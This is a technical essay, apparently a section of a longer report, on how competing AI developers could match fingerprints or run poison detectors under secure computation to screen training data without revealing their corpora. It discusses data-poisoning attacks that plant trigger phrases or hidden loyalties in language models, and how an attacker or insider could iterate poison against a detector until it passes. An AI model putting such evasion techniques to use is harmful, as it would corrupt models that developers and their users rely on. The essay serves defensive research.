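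Developers could match embeddings privately by converting each one into a bit string, with each bit recording which side of a random plane the embedding falls on. The *DecomposeRL* threshold for similar meaning, a cosine similarity of 0.70, would correspond to about 129 differing bits out of 511, almost the same as xDup's threshold. Rausch and colleagues say their protocol works with any method of producing bit strings. However, the conversion would not make the protocol faster, and nobody has tested it on poisoned text.

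The bigger difficulty is that an honest opinion can have the same meaning as poison. Travellers who really found the plane quiet and punctual will write comments that match the planted one. Removing everything with a similar meaning can also discard a lot of text. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a corpus of manufacturing text that shrank by about 80% after deduplication with MinHash and embeddings. This is useful for someone who wants one copy of each idea, but a poison screen that worked this way would discard much innocent text.

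### Where to set the threshold

A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that normally treated two training samples as duplicates at a similarity of 0.95. The developer lowered this to 0.80 when one of the samples came from a test of the model, because a missed copy would have spoiled the test.

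The developers can loosen the threshold by using shorter MinHash bands. The table shows the chance that two documents match if the same 112 numbers form 14 bands of eight or 28 bands of four.

| Similarity | 14 bands of eight | 28 bands of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.64 (the two versions of the comment) | 32% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.3% |

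The shorter bands catch nearly every copy with one changed word, but the small percentages at the bottom of the table matter because a million candidates and a million list entries form a trillion pairs. If one pair in a million has a similarity of 0.1, perhaps because both pages contain the same cookie notice, the shorter bands would produce about 3,000 false matches and the longer ones probably none. In a 250-document attack on a pool like the one behind *Olmo 3*, most batches of a million candidates would contain no poison, so every match in them would be false.

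Discarding 3,000 documents out of a million does a developer little harm if they are a random selection, but they may not be. Changing "always" to "never" affects the fingerprint as much as changing it to "usually", so near matching would also discard comments that contradict the poison. A loose threshold also makes false lists more powerful. A rival who wants A to discard a news agency's reports has to list every version of every story if matching is exact, but with near matching, one entry per story could remove all the lightly edited versions that newspapers have printed.

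## Running a poisoning detector on hidden text

Matching only finds poison that resembles something another developer has already flagged. To judge any other document, developer A needs a detector, and developer B may have a better one, perhaps because B trained it on attacks that A has never seen. But A doesn't want to show B the document, and B doesn't want to hand over the detector, since A could copy it and an attacker who obtained it could rewrite poisoned text until the detector missed it.

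Cryptographers call running one party's secret model on another party's secret input secure inference. It is much harder than matching. A small detector takes about five seconds to score one page this way, longer than two developers take to match a million fingerprints.

### What B could score

B's detector could be a classifier, a model trained to label text as poisoned or clean. It scores a text in one forward pass, a single run through the model's layers. Most current text classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Even a small one performs tens of billions of multiplications on a page of 512 tokens.

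B could also measure how improbable the text is under its language model. This also takes a forward pass, but through a much larger model that has to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position. A can make the same kind of measurement with its own large language model, so the joint version adds little.

An influence estimate predicts how training on a document would change a model's behaviour. It is the most direct test for poison, but B must already know which behaviour to look for. It also needs a backward pass, which computes how each of the model's parameters would change. The arithmetic has to be more precise than for a classifier, which can tolerate small errors as long as the right label still gets the highest score.

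A private classifier is therefore the strongest case for secure inference, if the classifier works. Detectors did badly on much of the poison that researchers have tried, and hiding the text can't make them more accurate.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Secret-shared numbers are easy to add, as in the flag count, but harder to multiply. If A and B each hold a piece of each of two hidden numbers, the product depends on A's piece of one number times B's piece of the other, which neither side can calculate alone.

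The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*. A dealer (or a separate protocol) prepares the triple in advance and gives A and B each one piece of every number. Suppose A's document contributes the number 6, B's detector multiplies it by a weight of 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 101.

| Number | A's piece | B's piece | Sum modulo 101 |
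|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, from the document | 50 | 57 | 6 |
| *y*, from the detector | 28 | 80 | 7 |
| *a* | 60 | 45 | 4 |
| *b* | 30 | 73 | 2 |
| *c* = *ab* | 91 | 18 | 8 |

1. Each side subtracts its piece of *a* from its piece of *x* and announces the result. A announces 91 and B announces 12, so both learn that *x* − *a* is 2.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. A announces 99 and B announces 7, so both learn that *y* − *b* is 5.
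3. Since *x* = *a* + 2 and *y* = *b* + 5, the product *xy* equals *c* + 2*b* + 5*a* + 10. Each side can work out its piece of this alone. A calculates 91 + 2 × 30 + 5 × 60 + 10, which leaves a remainder of 57. B calculates 18 + 2 × 73 + 5 × 45, which leaves 86.

The two pieces add up to 143, and subtracting 101 leaves 42, the product of 6 and 7. A and B keep their pieces private and use them as inputs to the next calculation.

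B learns nothing about *x* from the announced 2, because *a* was random and B has only one piece of it. A and B have to discard the triple afterwards. If they used the same *a* to hide another number, the difference between the two announcements would equal the difference between the two hidden numbers.

The same method works for whole tables of numbers. A and B can do all the multiplications in one layer of a model with a single exchange of messages, so this part of the detector has fairly low overhead.

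### Why softmax takes longer

A transformer also has steps that are not additions or multiplications. The most troublesome is softmax, which turns a list of scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>m</sub>* into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(*s*)<sub>*i*</sub> = *e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + *e*<sup>*s<sub>m</sub>*</sup>)

These weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. BERT-base, a small transformer that researchers often use for classification, has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each. On a text of 512 tokens, it calculates about 38 million exponentials.

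Protocols approximate the exponential with simple formulas, each accurate over a short range, because A and B can't get pieces of an exponential by taking the exponential of their pieces. The two sides then have to use the right formula for a hidden number without either learning which range the number falls in. This requires comparisons, each of which depends on all the digits of a number at once. Softmax also needs a division and, in practice, a search for the largest score. Two other standard steps, GELU and LayerNorm, involve similar curves and divisions.

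Ouyang, Lin and Ji (2023) measured the effect in *SELECTFORMER*, using a popular MPC framework. Softmax accounted for 81.9% of the traffic in one transformer layer and needed 142 rounds of messages. Running BERT on four short texts took 3,252 rounds, 245 gigabytes of traffic and about 46 minutes. With a network delay of 100 milliseconds per round, A and B would spend more than five of those minutes waiting for messages.

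Newer systems avoid most of the messages through function secret sharing, which splits a test instead of a number. Suppose the hidden number is 6 and the servers need to check whether it is below 10. A dealer picks a random mask, say 20, and encodes the test "below 30" in two keys, one per server. The servers see only the masked number, 26. Each server applies its key to 26 and gets a random-looking piece, and the two pieces add up to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The servers exchange no messages during the test, but the dealer has to prepare new keys for every comparison in every document. The dealer also has to keep the mask secret, because a server that had the mask could subtract it from 26 and recover the 6.

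Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, used this method to run BERT-base on 128 tokens in 1.15 seconds. Softmax took only 160 milliseconds of that, and rounding took 204. Rounding is needed because MPC works with whole numbers. It stores each fraction multiplied by a large number, then has to scale the result back down after each multiplication.

### How large a detector can be

Published results for private transformer inference are hard to compare. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems and checked all 1,891 pairs on eight points, such as what each system protects, which parties might cheat or collude, and whether the reported time includes preparation. Only one pair was directly comparable, because one team had reimplemented the other's system. In 1,422 pairs, the systems differed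 in their security assumptions or number of parties.

Better cryptography contributed to the reported speedup in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only cause. The systems also differed from their predecessors in the model, hardware, network or what the timing covered. Only four of the 62 papers describe systems that withstand malicious parties, the protection rival developers would want.

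The largest model run with full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and it has not grown since. These figures exclude two larger models: one with 16.4 billion parameters that uses only about 2.8 billion for each token, and one with 70 billion that was only partly encrypted. The biggest public models have passed a trillion parameters, so B could not use its best model as a private detector.

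Das and colleagues also projected what larger models would need for one forward pass. Their table covers four systems, two of which use homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

| System and test conditions | 7 to 13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer, GPUs, preparation not counted | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
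| PUMA: three parties, 20-gigabit network | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee: homomorphic encryption combined with MPC, two parties, ordinary processors | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, four GPUs, average over 32 texts | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |

The projections are rough. For SIGMA, Das and colleagues fitted a curve to several model sizes, and a curve fitted only to the smaller models predicted the 13-billion-parameter result to within 8%. Where a paper reported only one large model, they scaled that measurement using theoretical growth rates. A 405-billion-parameter model is 31 times the size of the largest model in their data, so they trust only the order of magnitude. The PUMA row also understates the work a detector would do, because it covers one additional token after the system has processed the rest of the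 text, and a detector has to process the whole document.

At SIGMA's projected speed, a 70-billion-parameter detector would need 3.6 years and 1.4 exabytes of keys to score a million candidates, so a small classifier is the only realistic choice.

### A million candidates with a small classifier

BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the 13-billion-parameter record. The table shows the speeds that Ma and colleagues measured, multiplied by a million.

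| Length of each text | Time per text | Data sent by each side per text | A million texts on one pair of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 0.55 s | 0.18 GB | 6 days, 0.18 PB |
| 128 tokens | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB | 13 days, 0.89 PB |
| 512 tokens | 5.3 s | 6.3 GB | 62 days, 6.3 PB |

Without protection, a modern GPU could do the 512-token job in well under an hour. A hundred pairs of machines would cut the 62 days to about 15 hours, but they would still need to exchange the same 6.3 petabytes in each direction.

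For two companies, even 62 days is optimistic:

- **Network:** Ma and colleagues give a formula for slower connections. At one gigabyte per second, moving the data for a million pages would take 146 days, or half that if the connection carried both directions at full speed at once. At 400 megabytes per second, it would take a year.
- **Keys:** The dealer has to supply 13.7 gigabytes of keys for each text of 128 tokens. Ma and colleagues give no figure for 512 tokens. If the keys grow at least in proportion to the length, a million pages would need 55 petabytes or more, several times the data that the two sides exchange.
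- **Secret weights:** The system treats the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise. B's weights would have to stay hidden, so more of the multiplications would need triples.
- **Trust:** The security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol and that neither colludes with the other or the dealer.

These figures are for one detector and would triple if A also wanted scores from C and D. Scoring ten billion documents would take one pair of machines more than 1,600 years.

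Shorter texts take much less computation because each token interacts with every other token. If A is mainly worried about planted comments, it can cut them out of their pages and score them separately. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, which would be about 34,000 in a million. With one comment of up to 128 tokens from each of those pages, one pair of machines could finish in 11 hours, with each side sending about 30 terabytes.

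### Scoring training data before buying it

Nobody has published a test of a poisoning detector in this setting. The closest precedents come from data markets, where a buyer wants to know how useful a dataset is but the seller won't show it before the sale. The buyer's model corresponds to B's detector, and the seller's data to A's candidates.

Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2022), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, used an influence estimate. The buyer has a trained model and a set of test examples, and wants to predict how much the model's error on the test would change if it also trained on a new example *z*. Their approximation is

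change in test error ≈ −*v* · *g*(*z*), where *v* = *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>test</sub>

Here *g*(*z*) is the gradient for the new example, a list of numbers showing how the error on *z* changes with each of the model's parameters. The average gradient over the test examples is *g*<sub>test</sub>. *H* is a matrix describing how the gradient on the buyer's existing training data changes as the parameters change.

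Inverting *H* is the slow part, but it involves only the buyer's data, so the buyer can calculate *v* once, without encryption, and reuse it for every seller. The two sides need MPC only to calculate *g*(*z*) and multiply it by *v*, which takes about as much computation as one pass of private training over the same data.

B could adapt this to detect poison by testing for an unwanted behaviour, such as producing nonsense after a certain trigger phrase. A document that made the nonsense easier to predict would be suspicious. This would suit a developer that has noticed something odd in a trained model and wants to help others find the cause.

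Xu and colleagues tested ordinary data quality, and only with logistic regression, a very simple classifier. When they mislabelled handwritten digits at different rates in ten datasets, the estimate ranked the datasets almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96. On breast cancer data, the correlation was 0.88, and 0.84 when they flipped up to half of the labels. In one test with an unusual mix of planes and cars, it was only 0.25.

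They also tried a score that takes less computation, the size of the gradient, which measures how unfamiliar the data is to the model. It ranked the mislabelled datasets in exactly the wrong order, because it can't distinguish useful new data from errors. B would face the same problem with any score based on unfamiliarity.

These results are far from showing how to find a poisoned web page. Xu and colleagues ranked whole datasets, whereas A needs to judge each document. Their mathematics also assumes an error curve with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have.

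*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to transformers. In tests without encryption, its estimates correlated with the measured value of the data at above 0.8 in every case. The protocol also protects against a buyer or seller who deviates from it, if the dealer stays honest. The seller commits to its dataset in advance, and checking 32 megabytes of data against the commitment takes about two milliseconds, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier method. The same technique might let B prove, with little computation, that it used one fixed detector throughout.

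The valuation itself is still slow, taking about two hours for one batch of data with a large transformer. At 32 examples per batch, the size used in most of the experiments, valuing a million candidates would take about seven years.

### Small proxies and shortlists

Ouyang and colleagues had the more modest aim of helping a buyer select the most useful fifth of a dataset. The buyer scores each example by how uncertain its model is about it. Only the order of the scores matters, so the buyer can use a crude copy of the model, called a proxy.

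1. The buyer pays for a small random sample of the data, 3,521 examples on average, and sees it in the clear.
2. It builds proxies from the first few layers of its model. Small neural networks replace softmax and the other difficult steps, and the buyer trains them on the sample to imitate the originals. One of these networks can squeeze a list of 512 scores down to two numbers, so very few comparisons remain.
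3. The two sides run the smallest proxy on all the data under MPC and keep the 30% with the highest uncertainty.
4. They run a larger proxy on that shortlist and keep the top 20% of the original data.

This took about 20 hours for 42,000 film-review snippets, while running the full model under MPC would have taken 3,740 hours. A model trained on the selected snippets reached 82.34% accuracy, compared with 82.32% when the full model made the selection and 79.08% with random selection. The largest accuracy loss across the language tests was about 1.5 percentage points.

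The 3,740-hour figure is now largely out of date. It works out to more than five minutes per snippet, while the 2026 tests by Ma and colleagues took about one second for 128 tokens. Those tests used faster hardware, a dealer and public weights, so better cryptography explains only part of the speedup. Using a smaller model still helps, because it needs fewer keys under any protocol. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a model designed to use few comparisons, 12,624 per sample, which needs just over 10 megabytes of keys per server. A million samples would need about 10 terabytes per server.

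A proxy that is good at finding the most useful fifth of a dataset may still miss poison, which could be one document in 39 million. Documents that the first proxy rejects never reach the better one. B also needs examples of poison to train a proxy, and a random sample of A's documents would probably contain none.

Still, a proxy doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. In the attack by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few, so removing 150 of 250 might prevent it, at least until the attacker planted more.

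### What the cheaper designs give away

The developers can save more time by protecting less information. The table shows what each side would reveal besides the scores. The times are for a million candidates on one machine or one pair of machines. They come from different systems, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Design | Time | What A reveals | What B reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-base classifier under MPC | 62 days | Number and length of texts | The model's structure |
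| Proxies and shortlists, at 2023 speeds | 20 days | A few thousand documents, and how the rest rank | The proxies' structure |
| The full classifier, but only on pages with comments | 2 days | Number of such pages | The model's structure |
| Public encoder and secret predictor | 5 to 25 days, if text behaves like images and sound | Number of texts | Which encoder it uses, and perhaps an easier way to copy the predictor |
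| B sends A the detector | Under an hour | Nothing | The whole detector |
| A sends B the text | Under an hour | Every candidate | Nothing |

A can choose a shortlist on its own, without revealing which pages it left out. It could pick comment sections, for example, or start with near matches. A loose threshold could produce about 3,000 false matches in a batch of a million candidates, and one pair of machines could score all of those matches in less than five hours. But A has to guess where the poison is, and a shortlist of comment sections would miss an expired domain that an attacker has bought.

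The public-encoder design works because much of a detector need not be secret. An encoder is a general-purpose model that turns an input into a list of numbers describing it, called features, and anyone can download one. In *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the data's owner runs the encoder without encryption and encrypts only the features. The other side then runs a small secret predictor on them using homomorphic encryption. Each input takes 0.4 to 2.2 seconds and at most 10.8 megabytes of traffic. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, one side sends almost 600 times that much for a 512-token page.

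A might find it easier to copy B's predictor this way, because A sees both the features that go in and the score that comes out, and the link between them is simpler than the link between raw text and score. Wei and colleagues try to prevent this by taking features from several layers of the encoder and scrambling them with fixed random projections. In the attacks they tried, access to the encoder gave no consistent advantage. However, they assume that users submit features from real inputs, and a rival could make up features to probe the predictor. They also tested only images and sound. For text, B would first have to find out whether a public encoder preserves the clues that its detector relies on. An attacker could also download the same encoder to practise on.

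Sending the detector to A is by far the fastest option and the only one in the table that could cover a whole corpus. A could score ten billion documents in a few thousand GPU-hours, and B would learn nothing about them. But B would lose control of the detector and could not take it back if it leaked. This matters little for a detector that looks for nonsense after a trigger phrase, because A could build its own. A detector trained on rare attacks is more useful to A, but also to an attacker. B could limit the risk by sending A an older version, or by running the detector in a trusted execution environment that neither company can look inside.

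## Who learns the outputs and what they can infer

Whether the four developers match fingerprints or score text, they have to decide who sees the output. The security proofs don't settle this choice. If the output is badly chosen, a protocol that works perfectly can still reveal which archives a developer has collected.

### Choosing who sees what

In the table, A submits a batch of candidates and B, C and D submit their suspicion lists. The developers can combine some of the rules, for example by requiring two flags and hiding who raised them.

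| Output rule | What it lets the developers do | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Only A learns which of its candidates match | A can drop or inspect those pages | A learns that another developer collected and flagged them |
| All four learn the matching items | Everyone can remove the pages and compare notes | Everyone also learns that A was considering them |
| All four learn only how many items match | They can decide whether a fuller exchange is worthwhile | The size of the overlap, and individual items if someone repeats the run with different inputs |
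| A learns an item only if enough others flagged it | A can drop pages with less fear of a false alarm | Flags that several developers share, and single flags if developers collude |
| A also learns who flagged each item | A can ask them why, or discount a developer with a poor record | Which rivals hold the page |
| The flaggers stay anonymous | A can drop the page but doesn't know whom to ask | That someone holds it, and exactly who if all three others flagged it |
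| The result stays secret-shared | Another private computation can use it | Nothing until that computation produces an answer |

Yang and colleagues argue for naming the holders when participants are accountable for what they contribute, as when banks trace suspicious accounts together. The argument also applies to poisoning, because if D fills its list with false flags, A can trace them to D only if it knows who raised them. But naming the holders also lets A gradually learn more about what each rival collects.

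A threshold hides single flags only if the developers don't collude. Suppose A can see a page only if it has two flags, and B secretly works with A. B's list has room for 1,048,576 entries, so B can put all of A's million candidate pages on it. Every candidate then has one flag, so A sees each one that only C or only D has flagged.

Keeping the result secret-shared discloses the least. The developers could find near matches and pass them straight to B's detector without A learning which pages had matched. But processing only the matches would reveal how many there were, so the detector would have to process all million candidates, which would take the 62 days given in the previous section.

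The parties also need a rule for how much of a detector's score each of them sees. Xu and colleagues let both sides see the value they compute, but suggest a stricter option in which the model's owner sets a threshold in advance and the protocol reveals only whether the value passes it.

### Checking whether a rival holds an archive

Suppose D wants to know whether A has collected a newspaper's archive. D subscribes to the newspaper, downloads a million articles and enters their fingerprints as its batch of candidates. D follows the protocol, and the other developers can't tell this batch from any other.

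What D learns depends on what A enters. If A enters its whole corpus and has the archive, nearly every article matches, though a dozen matches would have been enough for D to infer that A has it. If the newspaper has a paywall, the matches also suggest that A either bought the archive or copied it without permission. In the deduplication protocol of Abadi and colleagues, each client learns this kind of information about every other client. Clients who are training a model together may accept that, but rivals probably wouldn't.

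If A enters only its suspicion list, D sees a match only for an article that A both holds and distrusts. This is much safer for any single document. If A's corpus is as large as the pool behind *Olmo 3*, its list covers about one document in 9,250, so D learns almost nothing about whether A has a particular article when there is no match.

The list gives large collections much less protection, because it is a sample of A's corpus. If A's false alarms are spread evenly, about 108 of the million articles will be on the list, and D would need to submit only about 28,000 articles for a 95% chance of at least one match. Professionally edited articles are probably flagged less often than comment sections, so D might need several times as many, but it can submit a million in a single run.

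A can protect itself by entering only flagged pages from the public crawl and leaving out licensed or sensitive sources. A match on a public page reveals little, since everyone knows A crawls the web. The other developers would lose warnings about poison in archives that several of them had bought, but outsiders find it harder to plant text there than on an open web page.

### Recovering items from a count

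The developers might try to prevent this by revealing only the number of matches. D would still learn that A has the archive, since a count of 108 shows this as clearly as a list of the 108 articles would.

Repeated counts can also reveal which articles matched. Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, were the first to study this risk. Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Output*, explain their method with an example of six items, two of which are on the other party's list. If the items are articles 1 to 6, and A has flagged 1 and 2, D proceeds as follows:

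1. D enters all six and gets a count of 2.
2. D enters articles 1, 2 and 3 and again gets 2. Articles 4, 5 and 6 therefore can't be on the list.
3. D enters articles 1 and 2 and still gets 2. Both are on the list, and article 3 is not.

This takes three runs instead of the six that D would need to test each article separately. The saving grows when matches are rare, because D can rule out large groups at once. To find 108 flagged articles among a million, D would need around 1,400 runs, or about 12 hours at 30 seconds a run.

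Published accounts disagree about how many runs the method needs. Falzon and Tang (2025) wrote in *Learning from Functionality Outputs* that the number grows with the logarithm of the number of items tested. Raguso and colleagues give a worst case that grows in proportion to the number of items, and their experiments support this. The higher estimate has to be right when about half of the items match. A count between 0 and 10,000 carries at most 13.3 bits of information, so settling 10,000 unpredictable yes-or-no questions would take at least about 750 runs.

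An attacker can identify more members by guessing which items are likely to match. Guo and colleagues simulated contact tracing for COVID-19, in which people with certain features were more likely to be infected. An attack that used those features identified an average of 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs, 1.5 times as many as one that ignored them. Across three scenarios, their attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average. D could likewise start with the articles that a detector is most likely to flag.

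Jiang, Du and Yan (2023) studied in *AnonPSI* how an attacker should use a small number of runs. Suppose the attacker knows that three of eight people are on a list and has one run left. Testing four people reveals whether each person is on the list for an average of 0.57 people, while testing two does so for 0.93, because a smaller group is more likely to be all on the list or all off it. A second attack in *AnonPSI* allows some mistakes. On shopping data from the Chinese site Taobao, it correctly classified about 14% of people after 10 runs, 35% after 20 and most of them after 50.

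Totals reveal even more than counts. Suppose B returned the sum of its detector's scores for the matching pages, with each score multiplied by a weight that A chooses. Falzon and Tang show that A can get several answers from one such total. If scores run from 0 to 100, A can give three pages the weights 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000. A total of 4,070,000 then means that the third page scored 4, the second scored 70 and the first either scored 0 or didn't match.

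Rejecting such lopsided weights would not stop a second attack by Falzon and Tang, which uses random weights. It looks for the fewest matches that could produce all the totals. With ten matches among 1,000 items, it recovered all ten and their exact values from 133 runs. A developer who honestly ran many different analyses on the same data could collect enough totals for this attack without planning to.

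Raguso and colleagues show that when developers merge their suspicion lists into a single blocklist, D can use two runs to identify entries that came from others. D enters one list in the first run and a list that shares no entries with it in the second. Any entry that appears in both results must have come from another developer. They tested this with a million entries on the other party's list, and the calculation took at most a few seconds.

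Some protocols also reveal more than their stated output. Raguso and colleagues examined a Meta protocol for matching customer records on several identifiers, such as email address and phone number. To save time, it shows one party which disguised values occur together in the other's records. That party could choose its own records so that a single run let it undo the disguise for every value it also held. Meta's developers acknowledged the leak and said no live system uses the protocol. AI developers who want to match pages on both address and content should check for the same problem.

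### Limits and audits

Companies often limit how many queries an outsider can make, and Jiang and colleagues mention a cap of 15 a day. Such a cap would slow the attacks on counts. Raguso and colleagues warn against setting the cap just below what the best known attack needs, because attacks improve. They recommend basing it on a proof of the minimum number of queries any attack would need.

A cap is much less effective when A learns which candidates match, because one run then reveals whether each of a million candidates matches. The cap would have to limit candidates instead of runs, and it would have to be high, since a developer with ten billion documents to check needs 9,540 batches. D needs only 28,000 articles for its test, less than 0.0003% of the ten billion.

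Requiring everyone to commit to a fixed set of inputs blocks the search in the six-article example, because D can no longer enter different subsets. Raguso and colleagues describe a system that enforces this commitment across runs. But the developers have to keep adding new candidates, and each addition is a new query. If D adds one article and the count rises by one, D knows that the article matched.

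Google's *Private Join and Compute* is a tool for computing statistics on the overlap of two datasets. Its documentation warns that the protocol does not check whether inputs are real, and suggests outside enforcement such as code audits. Falzon and Tang describe a stronger safeguard for advertising, in which an auditing firm approves each claimed purchase before the computation.

The four developers could let an auditor inspect random entries from each batch. If D put all 28,000 articles in one batch, a sample of 100 entries would include at least one article 94% of the time. D could avoid this by spreading the articles over all 9,540 batches, about three in each. The auditor would also need a reason to object to the articles, and might not have one. A newspaper's archive is an ordinary thing for an AI developer to consider for training, and if D does plan to train on it, the articles are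 genuine candidates.

### What noise does to a count of two

Differential privacy adds random noise to an answer to limit what it reveals about any one contribution. The parameter ε sets the limit. Changing one developer's flag can make any given answer at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times more or less likely, which is about 2.7 times when ε is 1. The developers have to generate the noise inside the protocol, because anyone who knew the noise could subtract it.

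The usual choice for a count is Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, which exceeds a distance *d* in either direction with probability *e*<sup>−ε*d*</sup>. In the first section's flag count, the true total was 2. If ε is 1 and the noisy total is rounded to a whole number, the result is 2 only when the noise is less than a half in either direction, which has probability 1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 39%. The result is 3 or more 30% of the time, and 1 or less another 30%.

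This protects A's flag, which B, C and D could otherwise work out exactly. They know everyone's data except the target's, which *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) treats as the worst case. If they start with even odds, they now guess A's flag correctly 70% of the time, and no answer can make them more than 73% sure.

However, the developers have to check a million candidate pages, and almost none have flags. The table shows what happens if they treat a page as suspicious when its noisy total rounds to 2 or more.

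| ε | A total of 2 comes out as 2 | Unflagged pages that look suspicious, per million | B, C and D guess A's flag correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 430,000 | 52% |
| 1 | 39% | 112,000 | 70% |
| 4 | 86% | 1,240 | 93% |
| 9 | 99% | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

No row gives both a usable screen and real protection for A's flag. Falzon and Tang suspected a similar problem in their setting, because differential privacy works best for statistics on large groups and these protocols may give answers about single records.

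Noise works much better on the size of an overlap. If two developers have 5,000 pages in common, noise with a scale of 1 typically changes the count by about one, which makes no difference to their decision. But it hides only whether a single page is in the overlap. D's test for the newspaper archive would still work, because a count of 108 would still be far from zero after the noise was added. To hide the whole archive, the noise would have to be about a hundred times larger. The developers could accept an overlap of 5,000 that was off by a hundred or so, provided they protected their largest sources separately.

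Someone can average out the noise by repeating a question. With 30 answers about the same page, each with fresh noise at ε = 1, the average rounds to the correct total about 95% of the time. To prevent this, the developers can reuse the same noisy answer when a question recurs, or spread one privacy budget over all the runs. The second approach multiplies the noise by the number of runs, so with 30 runs and a total ε of 1, a count of 2 would come out as 2 less than 2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues tested this approach and found that the noise made their attack less accurate but didn't stop it.

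### When a developer takes its answer and leaves

If several developers are due to receive an answer, one of them may get it first and stop the run. In the flag count, D could wait until A, B and C had announced their totals, work out how many developers had flagged the page, and withhold its own total so that the others couldn't. A protocol is fair if either everyone gets the answer or nobody does.

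In 1986 Richard Cleve proved a limit on fairness when two parties who don't trust each other exchange messages to agree on a random bit. If the protocol takes *r* rounds and honest parties reliably agree on the result, one party has an efficient strategy for stopping early that biases the other's result by at least some constant divided by *r*. More rounds can reduce the bias, but no practical number makes it negligible. The same limit applies to larger groups if half or more of the members may cheat together.

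The theorem is about coin tossing, but it also rules out fairness for any function that could be used to toss a coin. The flag count is one such function, because if each developer enters a random flag, the total is equally likely to be odd or even as long as at least one developer is honest. A fair protocol for the count would therefore also give a fair coin toss, so no protocol can guarantee a fair count for four developers if two of them may cheat.

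The theorem does not apply if at most one of the four developers cheats, and it does not mean that a developer who quits learns anything beyond its own answer. It also does not cover some functions. In 2008 Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell showed that two parties can fairly compute certain functions, including whether two secret bits are both 1. Two developers could use this to find out fairly whether they had both flagged a particular page.

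For other functions, the developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- **Outside helpers:** The developers secret-share their inputs among three independent servers. If at most one server cheats, the other two can deliver everyone's answer.
- **A referee on call:** The developers deposit encrypted information that a trusted outsider can use to complete the run if someone stops. The outsider does nothing otherwise.
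- **Gradual release:** The developers reveal the answer a little at a time, so that someone who quits is only slightly ahead. This works if the others have enough computing power to find the rest.
- **Deposits:** Each developer puts up money and loses it by stopping early. This makes quitting expensive without preventing it.

Letting only the asker learn the answer avoids unfairness within a single run, but the problem returns when two developers agree to check candidates against each other's lists. Developer A could check its candidates against B's list and then refuse to let B check against A's. They can reduce the risk by taking turns with small batches. If each turn covers 10,000 candidates, a developer that quits gets at most 10,000 answers without giving any in return. Four companies that expect to exchange warnings for years can also use a simpler remedy and expel a member that repeatedly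 quits this way.

### Keeping the detector secret

Answers can also help attackers, who may keep rewriting their poison until it gets through. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises this possibility for data filters and suggests that companies could restrict knowledge of how a filter works, even among their own staff, if attackers gain a large advantage from testing poison against it.

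The suggestion is tentative. The research organisation calls the piece a rough note, and the piece proposes experiments but reports none. It is mainly about attackers who want to give very capable future models a hidden loyalty to some person or group. Such attackers might be foreign hackers or a company's own employees, who have far better access than someone posting comments on web pages. But a sharing scheme extends access, because if B gives its detector to three rivals, an attacker can get it by compromising any of the four companies.

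But a detector kept inside one company protects only that company, while the same planted page can reach all four. Smaller developers may have no good detector of their own. Fewer people also test a secret detector, so its owner may not learn of a weakness until an attacker has used it. Forethought's own plan depends on this kind of testing, in which one team builds attacks against a fixed filter and another improves the filter in response.

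The two positions conflict less if the developers share flags but not their detectors, because flags give an attacker much slower feedback. Suppose an attacker has a helper inside A. If A can have B's detector score any text privately, the helper can submit a rewritten version and get a verdict in about five seconds, or some 16,000 verdicts a day on one pair of machines. If A can only match against B's suspicion list, the helper learns nothing by submitting a new version, because B has never seen it. The attacker has to publish the page, wait for B to crawl and check it, and then look for a match. Even then, finding no match may only mean that B's crawler missed the page.

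If the developers do offer private scoring, the stricter output rule from Xu and colleagues would slow an attacker by returning only a yes or no. The attacker could then see when a text passes, but not whether each small edit made it look less suspicious, as a numerical score would show. B could also limit how many texts each rival may submit. This works better here than for matching, because A can reserve B's detector for a short list of doubtful pages.

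B can slow the feedback further by waiting a month before adding new flags to its list, so an attacker has to wait at least that long to learn from each attempt. But A may have trained on the page by then.

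## Experiments with dishonest participants in joint training

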